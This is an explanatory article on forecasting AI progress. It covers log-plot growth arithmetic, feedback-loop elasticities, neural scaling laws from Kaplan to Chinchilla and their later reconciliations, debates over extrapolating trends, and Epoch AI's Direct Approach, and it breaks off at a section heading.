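# Forecasting AI progress with trend lines, feedback models and economic equilibrium

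## What do log plots, elasticities and feedback loops mean?

Forecasting AI progress means estimating how fast AI systems will gain abilities and when they will reach a given level, such as being able to do most paid office work. Forecasters include economists, AI researchers and staff at research organisations such as Epoch AI, which collects data on AI models, and METR, which tests them. They track growth in the computation used to train models, the money spent on that computation, and the length of the tasks the trained models can complete. Some forecasters extend this past growth into the future. Others model how AI that helps with AI research would change the growth, or use economic models to work out whether anyone would keep paying for it. All of them use the same few tools, most of which come from school algebra and introductory economics.

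### Growth on a log plot

A log plot is a graph on which equal distances stand for equal ratios. The step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100, and each factor of ten is called an order of magnitude. With time on an ordinary horizontal axis, a quantity that grows by a constant percentage traces a straight line, and faster growth makes the line steeper. CORE Econ's *Uneven development on a global scale*, a textbook chapter, shows the benefit using income per person in South Korea, China and India since 1960. On an ordinary axis, the three curves start bunched together near zero and then rise steeply. On a logarithmic axis, a reader can see that South Korea began about 30% ahead of India and that China's line steepens after the reforms of the late 1970s.

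A quantity x that grows at a constant percentage rate follows x(t) = x₀·e^(gt), where x₀ is the starting value and g is the continuous growth rate. Taking natural logarithms gives ln x = ln x₀ + g·t, which is a straight line with slope g when plotted against t. The quantity doubles whenever g·t rises by ln 2, so the doubling time is ln 2 / g.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computation used in AI training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If a quantity grows 4.5-fold a year, its continuous growth rate is g = ln 4.5 ≈ 1.504, and its doubling time is 0.693 / 1.504 ≈ 0.46 years, or 5.5 months. It grows tenfold in a little over 18 months and 3.4 million-fold in ten years. Small errors in the slope compound, so the ten-year factor is about one million at fourfold a year but nearly ten million at fivefold.

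The popular shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate breaks down here. Growth of 4.5-fold is growth of 350%, so the shortcut gives 2.4 months, less than half the true figure. (CORE Econ warns against the shortcut at high growth rates, but has the direction of the error backwards.)

A line on a log plot has a height and a slope, and people often confuse the two when they argue. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) gives METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability, but only 26 minutes at 80%. The doubling time is about the same at both reliability levels. If it is seven months, METR's original estimate, the gap amounts to about 17 months of growth.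 Someone who insists on 80% reliability should therefore expect models to reach a given time horizon about a year and a half later, but has no reason yet to expect slower growth.

### Power laws and elasticities

To see how one quantity responds to another, forecasters can plot them against each other instead of against time. Many such relations are power laws, y = a·x^b. Taking logarithms gives ln y = ln a + b·ln x, so a power law is a straight line with slope b when both axes are logarithmic. The early scaling laws, which relate a language model's error to its size, training data and computation, have roughly this shape, and b is negative because error falls as these grow.

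On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, the slope is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output for a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs fixed. For example, if y = 3·x^0.5, the elasticity is 0.5. Raising x from 100 to 10,000 raises y from 30 to 300, so the output grows by one order of magnitude when the input grows by two. Doubling x raises y by about 41%. If the plot is curved, the elasticity is the local slope and varies along the curve.

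Much AI forecasting combines the two kinds of plot. If x grows 4.5-fold a year and y has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to x, then y grows by 4.5^0.5, or 2.1-fold, a year. When the plots of input against time and output against input are both straight lines, the plot of output against time is straight too. If either of the first two bends, so does the third, unless the other bends in a way that offsets it.

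### Training compute, efficiency and effective compute

The input that forecasters watch most closely is training compute, written T, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. When developers disclose their hardware, forecasters can calculate T by multiplication. Epoch AI gives an example of 2,500 chip-days on the V100, an Nvidia processor that performs 125 trillion operations a second at full speed. Multiplying that speed by 30% utilisation, 86,400 seconds per day and 2,500 chip-days gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

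Compute alone understates progress, because researchers also learn to get more out of each operation. Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, so A doubles when the compute needed halves. Despite its name, it also includes gains from better training data. Cunningham and colleagues give one measure: the training time needed to match the error of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

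Effective compute, A × T, is the amount of compute the old methods would have needed to match the new result. On a log plot, its slope is the sum of the slopes of A and T. With T growing 4.5-fold a year and A threefold, a common estimate, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year and doubles every 3.2 months.

This bookkeeping works only if an improvement reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, which may not be true. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer's compute saving was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. In such a case A depends on T, and some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas comes from using an old idea at a larger scale.

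### A loop that feeds its own growth

A feedback loop exists when a system's output becomes an input to its own later growth. AI has had such loops for a long time. For example, models help researchers write code, which they use to train better models. We can forecast very little from the fact that a loop exists without knowing its strength, which is an elasticity.

Fix the number of researchers and the stock of hardware, and suppose that the improvement made per year depends on the efficiency already reached: dA/dt = k·A^ε, where k is a constant. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, k·A^(ε−1). If ε is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. If ε is exactly 1, it never changes, and if ε is above 1, it climbs. Each doubling takes 2^(1−ε) times as long as the one before. Here is the time each doubling takes, in months, if the first takes twelve:

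| ε | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 | 48 | fading |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | steady |
| 1.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | accelerating |

With ε at 0.5, efficiency never stops rising, but its percentage growth rate declines. With ε at 1.5, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would take about 41 months in total. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. In practice, some limit missing from the equation has to slow growth before then.

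Real loops have several links, so Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each loop and then add the results for loops that run side by side. Suppose that 1% more efficiency raises a model's abilities by 0.5%, that 1% more ability raises the pace of algorithmic improvement by 0.8%, and that efficiency also affects that pace directly, with an elasticity of 0.3. The total is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.7, and growth fades. If the 0.8 were 1.6, the total would be 1.1 and the result would be self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising although outside inputs such as people and hardware are fixed.

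Cunningham and colleagues report that the elasticity ε is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has required ever more research effort. A historical trend can therefore be a straight line even when the feedback loop is fading, as long as the research workforce keeps growing. A steady loop, with ε about 1, would produce the same line with a constant workforce. The two cases can be told apart only when hiring stops or when AI starts to do the researchers' work.

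### Three families of method

The simplest forecasting method is to extend a trend, either in an output, such as METR's time horizon, or in the inputs behind it. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* extends inputs. It combines projected investment with the computation that a dollar buys, then adjusts for algorithmic progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND survey that language models largely drafted under human review, describes trend extension as firmly grounded in observed data. The survey also notes that the method assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Trend extension can estimate when a measured quantity will reach a given value if conditions persist.

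Extending trend lines works much less well for abilities that do not yet show up on any measure. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, reprints a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed the important uses of AI at the time. The table does not include programming, mathematics or image generation, and nobody could have forecast these by extending a trend line because there was not yet one to extend.

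Feedback models use equations to describe what produces the trend. Their builders have to choose which inputs matter and how easily one can replace another. They also have to assume that elasticities estimated from human research are informative about research done by AI. They can then ask whether progress would speed up, hold steady or fade as AI takes over more of the work, and how much help from AI would change the outcome. But the models depend on parameters that nobody has measured well. Sarma and colleagues complain that in one influential model of this kind, the uncertain parameters dominate the output.

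An equilibrium model accounts for who pays, which trend lines and feedback models do not. It is a set of equations for investment, prices and output that an economist solves together, so that each is consistent with the others. Firms build data centres because they expect returns. Those returns depend on how much work AI does, which in turn depends on the data centres, and the building boom pushes up the price of chips. The solution is a path over time on which everyone receives the income their spending relies on.

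In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), investment buys effective compute, effective compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and part of the output is reinvested. The model solves for the choices of an imaginary planner who maximises the value of people's consumption over time. It doesn't simulate a market, so its builders didn't have to guess how AI markets are structured. Users of such models must make many assumptions about how production works and how far ahead investors look, but they can then ask whether the spending behind a trend would be worthwhile and how it would affect the wider economy.

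Suppose spending on AI starts at 1% of a country's output and triples every year while the economy grows by 3% a year. Spending would equal the country's entire output in a little over four years. The trend line on a log plot continues past that point, but actual spending can't.

### What a straight line leaves open

Extending a straight line on a log plot assumes that whatever produced the past trend will continue, which the past data cannot confirm. In the standard S-curve, for example, growth starts out exponential, and its rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, which is hard to see in scattered data. If the initial doubling time was seven months, the curve reaches half its ceiling 22 months after that point, and its growth rate is then half what it was initially. In *Straight lines on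 graphs*, Joel Becker, who works at METR, counts about 20 effective data points in METR's series and thinks that is too few to reliably tell a break in the trend from noise.

Forecasters can compare curves by testing how well each one predicts data that were not used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this with several curves for each of four measures of AI ability and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three. This is a better test than judging a chart by eye, though the held-out data also come from the past.

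It is just as easy to predict a bend in a trend too early as to miss one. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) published a preprint on METR's trend. According to *Empiricists vs Extrapolators*, a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation that is unsympathetic to the preprint, they argued that the apparent exponential was an S-curve about to flatten, and on the same day OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the exponential. Those releases are evidence against the predicted timing, but they cannot show that the trend has no ceiling.

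In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential ends, but not necessarily when people expect. He recommends studying the underlying process. For example, someone who knows how many people are still susceptible can say roughly when an epidemic will slow. Without such knowledge, he would expect a trend to last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, this gives the AI trend another seven years, with a 22% chance of less than two. The rule is crude, since counting from 2017 changes the answer, and he admits that he does not know what the distribution behind the 22% means for AI.

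*The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls extrapolation without a causal explanation "mysticism". That seems too strong, since a line can predict well before anyone knows why, and Becker reports that straight lines have beaten people's guesses often enough to persuade doubters. But it is fair to ask for a cause, and for AI part of the cause is known. Abilities have risen while compute, which someone had to pay for, grew several-fold a year. In a simple model that Becker built with two co-authors, slower growth in compute delays the milestones substantially. He now suspects that remarkable milestones will arrive before any slowdown has much effect, and AI's own research labour might offset the slowdown. Either way, extending the trend line for abilities also involves assumptions about future compute and the money to pay for it.

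## What did the early scaling laws show?

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at Baidu, OpenAI and DeepMind trained hundreds of neural networks to measure how much a model improves with more data, compute or parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). Error fell with surprising regularity, roughly following a power law, which suggested that forecasters could use training compute to predict progress.

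The error in these laws measures only how well a language model predicts text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its error is the average of −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. An error of 2.3 nats means that the right token typically got a probability of about 10%, and an error of 1.6 nats means about 20%. Nobody pays for low error itself, and none of these laws describes how well a model passes exams or writes software.

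### Lines for data, size and compute

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained models on subsets of each dataset, with sizes spanning two to three orders of magnitude, and searched for the model size that gave the lowest error on each subset. The work took about 50 years of processor time. In all four fields the error followed a power law in the amount of data, but the exponents differed widely. The exponent was −0.0656 for models that predict words and −0.309 for image classification, so halving the error takes about 39,000 times the data for words and about nine times for images. Existing theory had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, which would require four times or twice the data.

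Better designs moved the line down without making it steeper. Two quite different kinds of network had exponents within about 1% of each other for word prediction. The Transformer is an exception, because its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Some runs drifted above the line at the largest data sizes. Hestness and colleagues attributed this to bad tuning, and more tuning closed much of the gap. They were probably right, but treating every departure from a line as a fault to fix makes the results more likely to fit one.

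Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers and varied model size and compute as well as data. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their training sets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. When only one of the three inputs was scarce, the error L fitted a power law in that input. Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and T the training compute in petaflop-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations each).

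| Scarce input | Fitted law | Cut in error from ten times more |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 16% |
| Data | L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 20% |
| Compute | L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / T)^0.050 | 11% |

The compute law assumes that the developer splits compute optimally between model size and data. It held over eight orders of magnitude in compute. With the number of parameters fixed, varying the network's depth and width over a wide range changed the error by only a few percent.

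With an exponent of only 0.050, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05) = 0.891, which is the 11% cut in the table. To halve the error, a developer needs 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times. This figure is sensitive to the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues got an exponent of 0.057 when they fitted their raw data, before correcting for batch size (the amount of text a model processes between updates). With that exponent, halving the error takes about 190,000 times the compute.

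Kaplan and colleagues also worked out where their laws had to fail. On their fits, the best use of extra compute was to train much bigger models on only slightly more text, with data growing roughly as T^0.26, where T is training compute. But the data law limits how low the error can go with that much text. This limit falls only as about T^(−0.03), while the error in the compute law falls as T^(−0.05), so the compute law eventually predicts an error below the limit. The two lines cross at around 10,000 petaflop-days and 1.7 nats, though the compute figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. Beyond that point, at least one of the laws is wrong. They guessed that the crossing might mark the point where a model has extracted all the reliable information in text.

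### A floor under the error

A simpler reason those formulas cannot hold for ever is that they let the error fall to zero, even though text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can complete "my cousin's birthday is in" with certainty, for example. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) therefore added a constant, giving L = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α, where x is model size or compute and L∞ is the floor. They trained Transformers on about 100 million web images at several resolutions, about 100 hours of video, images with captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems.

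The formula fitted all of these. For ordinary pixel images, the compute exponent ranged from 0.10 at 32 × 32 pixels to 0.19 at 8 × 8, and billion-parameter models came close to the floor of about 3.1 nats per token on the 8 × 8 images. For language, the team could not yet estimate a floor, even with data from GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. But those data did test the compute law on a model with more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest in the original fit. The exponent for GPT-3 and its smaller versions was 0.048, compared with 0.050 in the original fit.

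At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, did fit a floor for language. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. People call the result the Chinchilla law, after the model the team built to test it:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

The fitted values are E = 1.69, a = 406.4, b = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The term a/N^α is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and b/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. Both terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, leaving E, the irreducible error. In theory, E is the entropy of text, meaning a perfect predictor's average surprise at the next token. If E is 1.69 nats, even a perfect predictor would typically give the actual next token a probability of 18%.

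In practice E is a fitted constant. Nobody has trained a language model with a loss as low as E, so researchers estimate it by extending the curve to infinite N and D. The estimate depends on the text and on how the tokeniser splits it. Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), partly reconstructed the original data, refitted the law and got an E of 1.82. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training data, the refit reduces the estimated room for improvement from about 0.23 nats to 0.16.

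A developer can also use the formula to split a compute budget between parameters and tokens. Training takes about T = 6ND operations, so with T fixed, more parameters mean fewer tokens. Minimising L under that constraint gives α·a/N^α = β·b/D^β. The two penalties therefore stay in a fixed ratio as the budget grows, and the best N grows as T^(β/(α+β)), an exponent of 0.46 with the unrounded values of α and β. Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.50 and 0.49 from two other methods that do not rely on the formula. All three results imply that parameters and training text should grow at about the same rate.

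They tested this advice against Gopher, DeepMind's existing model, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Using the same amount of compute, they trained Chinchilla, a model with a quarter as many parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every evaluation. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6%, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

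### Two clean lines with different slopes

Kaplan and colleagues had drawn quite different advice from equally tidy data. Their fit has the best model size growing as T^0.73. A thousandfold increase in compute then calls for 155 times the parameters and 6.5 times the text, whereas an exponent of 0.50 gives about 32 times as much of each. Developers followed the advice and trained GPT-3, Gopher and several other large models on roughly 300 billion tokens each, whatever the model's size, which wasted much of the compute.

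Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it over the course of a run. The earlier team had used one long schedule for everything, which would make short runs look worse than they needed to be. This was a plausible explanation, and it turned out to be mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, analysed more than 900 training runs. They reproduced the old result and then changed the procedure step by step. These are their figures for one of two datasets, where R² is the share of the variation that the fitted line accounts for:

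| Procedure | Exponent of best model size | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Old procedure, reproduced | 0.86 | 0.998 |
| Also count the compute of the final layer | 0.70 | 0.998 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.994 |
| Also fit the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.999 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate for each model size, with no schedule | 0.52 | 0.998 |

The starting point is 0.86 rather than 0.73 because the original team's raw exponent was 0.88, before its batch-size correction. The warm-up is the opening phase of a run, when the learning rate climbs from near zero. The old warm-up was so long that small models could use up their compute before it ended. Every line in the table would look convincing because the fit was nearly perfect throughout, yet the slope fell by 40% from top to bottom.

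Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the gap to the original team's parameter count, which left out the embedding table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. That table is a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but it was a big share in the small models of 2020. Pearce and Song generated artificial data from the Chinchilla law, counted parameters the old way over the old range of sizes, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. Counted that way, the relation is a curve rather than a power law, but part of the curve looks like a straight line. Porian and colleagues attribute more of the gap to warm-up and tuning, but both teams found that the learning-rate schedule matters little.

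So a good fit is evidence that a line describes the data within the range measured, for one way of counting and one way of training. It is much weaker evidence about the slope beyond that range, where small errors grow. For example, two of the Chinchilla team's methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the first implies training on 20 billion tokens and the second on 27 billion. For 10 trillion parameters, the figures are 216 trillion and 1,425 trillion. The error range reported for the 0.46 exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was far too narrow. The exponent itself came from faulty fitting, and the refit in *Chinchilla Scaling* gives 0.51.

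The choice of runs also affects how well a scaling law predicts. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted laws to runs with a single ratio of tokens to parameters, then used them to predict runs with other ratios. The average R² on the new runs was 0.78 for the Chinchilla formula and 0.50 for the older one. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, concludes that choices of this kind can change the findings significantly, and that many papers omit details needed to replicate their findings.

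In hindsight, the crossing lines of 2020 were a clue that data should grow faster than T^0.26. If data grow as T^0.5 instead, the limit that data set on the error falls as T^(−0.0475), almost as fast as the error in the compute law, and the contradiction nearly disappears. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend at their largest budgets but did not include it in the Chinchilla law, so even their exponent for model size may be too high for very large models.

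### What physics contributed

Jared Kaplan was a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, and the search for these laws owes a lot to the habits of his field. A power law has no built-in scale, so multiplying the input by ten changes the output by a fixed factor, wherever you start. Physicists meet such laws near critical points, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism. In *Power-law Scaling to Assist with Key Challenges in Artificial Intelligence*, Meir, Sardi and colleagues (2022), who are also physicists, make the connection explicit. They found that the error of a network reading handwritten digits falls towards zero as a power of the number of examples. Physics mainly supplied the method of varying one quantity over many orders of magnitude, ignoring the small details, and seeing whether a line appears.

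The comparison with physics is limited because the exponents for neural networks depend on the task. Hestness and colleagues found values from −0.07 to −0.35. Near critical points, by contrast, very different materials share the same exponents, which is a large part of why physicists trust the theory. The best candidate for a shared exponent in neural networks was the one relating optimal model size to compute, which Henighan and colleagues put near 0.7 in every domain they tried. But they used much the same training recipe throughout, and the estimate for language has since dropped to about 0.5, so a bias common to their experiments may explain the agreement as well as a shared law does.

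Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, propose an explanation for the power law based on the idea that data vary in far fewer independent ways, d, than their raw size suggests. Photographs of one face contain millions of pixels but differ mostly in angle, lighting and expression. Suppose that a model with N parameters divides this d-dimensional space into about N cells and fits a straight-line approximation in each. The width of a cell is then proportional to N^(−1/d). The approximation is off by an amount proportional to the width squared, and the loss L grows as the square of that amount, so L ∝ N^(−4/d). For the measured exponent of 0.076, d would have to be about 53.

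They confirmed the relation in an artificial set-up where one network learns to imitate another and the researcher can choose d. They also tested it on image classifiers and small language models. However, the survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counts at least three distinct, competing explanations of this type of scaling.

Bahri and colleagues, in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), distinguish two ways in which error can fall. In variance-limited scaling, either data or model size grows while the other stays fixed, and the error approaches a plateau. Under quite general assumptions, the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/x, where x is the growing input. In resolution-limited scaling, the fixed input is plentiful enough that it does not limit performance, and the error falls because the model captures finer detail.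 The small exponents that forecasters extrapolate come from resolution-limited scaling. According to *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024), these exponents depend on details of the dataset and the model.

The theories make a power law less surprising and identify what would have to stay the same for it to continue, but they don't justify extending it beyond the data. In the cell picture, d must be the same at the finer scales that only larger models will reach, and there must be enough data to fill the cells. Nobody can check in advance whether d will stay the same for text. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the theories explain the power law but not the formula's plateau, where error stops falling. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) says it is unclear how the theories carry over to large language models, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling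 Law?* (2025) still lists the reason for the power law as an open question.

Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without reference to most details of its molecules. Physicists can derive that law from the motion of molecules, so they know it breaks down in a dense gas, where the molecules get in each other's way. Scaling laws have no such derivation yet, and Kaplan and colleagues admit that without one it is hard to know when to trust the laws.

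### The scaling hypothesis

The best-known argument built on these laws is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, published in response to GPT-3. The argument runs roughly as follows. Error falls smoothly with scale and shows no sign of stopping. Much of the early fall comes from learning easy patterns such as spelling and grammar. After that, a model can improve only by learning rarer and harder patterns, such as facts, the course of an argument, or what a character in a story believes. To predict text as well as a person does, it would have to learn a good deal of what people know and how they reason. Developers therefore need a design that keeps improving with scale, a lot of text and a lot of compute, but not a new theory of intelligence. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) had already charted how fast the compute was growing.

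Only the first step of this argument rests on measurement. Researchers had measured the error on text outside the training data for models up to the size of GPT-3. Expecting the trend to continue was an extrapolation. The claim that lower error brings broader ability was an inference with some early support, since GPT-3 could do a range of tasks it had not been specifically trained for. The claim that the process leads all the way to human-level intelligence was a guess, and nothing on a scaling curve marks where that level is. Kaplan and colleagues were more careful. They wrote that researchers still needed to investigate whether lower error improves performance on tasks that matter, and that a smooth curve might hide abrupt changes in ability.

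Some early evidence counted against the strong version of the hypothesis. When Henighan and colleagues tested their models on mathematics problems harder than those in the training data, larger models did better only to the extent that they also did better on problems like those they were trained on. Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but lower in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

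Since 2020, models have gained many of the abilities that Gwern expected, which supports his argument. But this isn't a clean test, because developers have also changed how they train models. Above all, they have supplemented plain text prediction with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct or useful answers.

### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the same lines show terrible returns. Each step to the right on the logarithmic axes costs ten times as much as the last, so a line that seems to show steady progress becomes, on ordinary axes, a curve that drops at first and then runs almost flat. If a training run costs $10 million, halving its error with the 2020 exponent would cost about $10 trillion at the same price per operation. The paradox is that AI has nevertheless improved very quickly.

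The arithmetic is right, but the million-fold figure comes from a formula with no floor on the error. Under the Chinchilla law, no amount of compute can halve an error of about 1.9 nats, because the floor, E, is 1.69. Reducing the part of the error above the floor takes much less compute. Pearce and Song give its compute exponent as 0.178, so ten times the compute removes about a third of it and 50 times removes half. For similar models, halving the error can therefore be said to take a million times the compute, to take 50 times, or to be impossible, depending on the formula and on whether "error" means the total or only the part above the floor.

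The usual reply to Ord is that small drops in error can bring large gains in usefulness. Given the sizes and training data of Gopher and Chinchilla, the fitted law predicts errors that differ by only 1% to 2.5%, depending on whose constants one uses. Yet Gopher got 40% of the MMLU questions wrong and Chinchilla 32%. Henighan and colleagues found something similar when they adapted image-generating models to classify photographs. Classification kept improving with model size along a power law, even at sizes where the error in generating images had almost reached its floor. This makes sense if most tokens are easy to predict and a few are decisive, as in a proof hundreds of tokens long that a single wrong sign can invalidate.

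That answers half of the objection, because an 11% cut in error may raise value by far more than 11%. But the next cut will be just as expensive, and neither example shows that the value of each cut will keep rising fast enough to justify spending ten times as much.

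## How does a forecaster get from training compute to abilities?

Scaling laws predict a future model's error from its training compute, but most people who ask for a forecast want to know whether the model will be able to do things like debug a program or write a research paper. Researchers have been trying to extend these predictions to abilities since 2022, first for single tests and later for ability in general.

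### Sudden jumps and smooth predictions

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models did little better than chance and larger ones did much better. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions that nevertheless came out well. For the first, the developers fitted a power law with a floor to the errors of small models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main run began, they used this law to predict GPT-4's final error on a body of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data, and the prediction was very accurate.

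The second prediction was about an ability. HumanEval is a test in which a model writes short Python functions, and the pass rate p is the chance that one attempt works. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted the law

average of −ln p = c·T^(−k)

where T is training compute and c and k are constants. Suppose that k is 0.2 and that a small model solves a typical problem in 1% of its attempts, so −ln p is 4.6. A thousand times the compute divides 4.6 by 1,000^0.2, or about 4, and the pass rate rises to 31%. A smooth law can therefore take a model from nearly useless to fairly good.

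The developers left out the 15 hardest problems because they could not estimate the logarithm of a pass rate close to zero. They sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and plotted the results for one group. They reported that the other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI also said that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one reasoning task, accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. The report gives no advance prediction for the simulated bar exam, where GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, around the bottom 10%. Because OpenAI kept GPT-4's training compute secret, outsiders could not repeat the forecasts.

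Later in 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the sudden jumps came from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the grader accepts only a perfect match. A model that gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability q¹⁰. As q climbs from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. If the grader gave credit for each correct token, the score would rise steadily. OpenAI's logarithm has much the same effect as per-token credit, because ln q¹⁰ is 10 ln q.

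This explained many of the jumps but solved only part of the forecaster's problem. Someone who needs a correct sum still wants to know when the all-or-nothing score will rise. Schaeffer and colleagues returned to this difficulty in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Multiple-choice scores are especially hard to predict because they depend on whether the right option gets more probability than each wrong one. A forecaster would have to predict how the probabilities of particular wrong answers change as models grow, and a scaling law for average error doesn't provide that.

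### Epoch's Direct Approach

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a method that needs no tests, which they called the Direct Approach. It starts from the gap between a model's error and the floor E in the Chinchilla law. If E is the entropy of human text, this gap is the average evidence, in nats per token, that the model's writing gives an ideal judge who has to decide whether a person or the model wrote it. The evidence adds up across tokens. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs ln 100 = 4.6 nats, which takes about 46 tokens if the gap is 0.1 nats and about 460 if it is 0.01.

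Human judges are slower than this, so Epoch AI multiplied the length by a "slowdown factor" with a median of 53. It then estimated that the model must be able to write between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens before an expert can reliably tell its text from a human expert's work. It based this range on the length of a scientific paper, reasoning that a model whose papers pass for real ones could probably automate much of science.

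To get a compute figure, the forecaster runs these steps backwards, starting from 21,000 tokens, the middle of the range on a log scale. With a slowdown of 53, the ideal judge would need about 400 tokens. To reach odds of 100 to 1 in that many tokens, the gap must be about 0.012 nats. Under the original Chinchilla constants, training a model with a gap that small takes a minimum of roughly 2 × 10³² operations, using 2023 algorithms. The constants from the refit in *Chinchilla Scaling* give a figure more than a hundred times lower.

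Epoch AI treats the result as a soft upper bound, because someone may find a way to automate reasoning with less compute than it takes to imitate human text this closely. To get a central estimate, it moved each compute requirement two-sevenths of the way towards 10²⁵ operations, measured in orders of magnitude. In the example, this lowers the requirement from 2 × 10³² to about 2 × 10³⁰ operations.

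The weakest assumption is the slowdown factor. Epoch AI took it from an internal poll, had no reliable data on how quickly trained judges spot a model's writing, and called it perhaps the most subjective parameter. Under the original constants, doubling the factor cuts the required compute about 90-fold. The poll gave a 15% chance that the factor is below 10 and a 15% chance that it is above 290. Raising it from 10 to 290 lowers the compute estimate by more than nine orders of magnitude.

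A large slowdown factor also weakens the argument. If judges are easy to fool, a model can pass for a scientist without doing sound science, so the compute it needs to fool them is not an upper bound on the compute it needs to replace scientists.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

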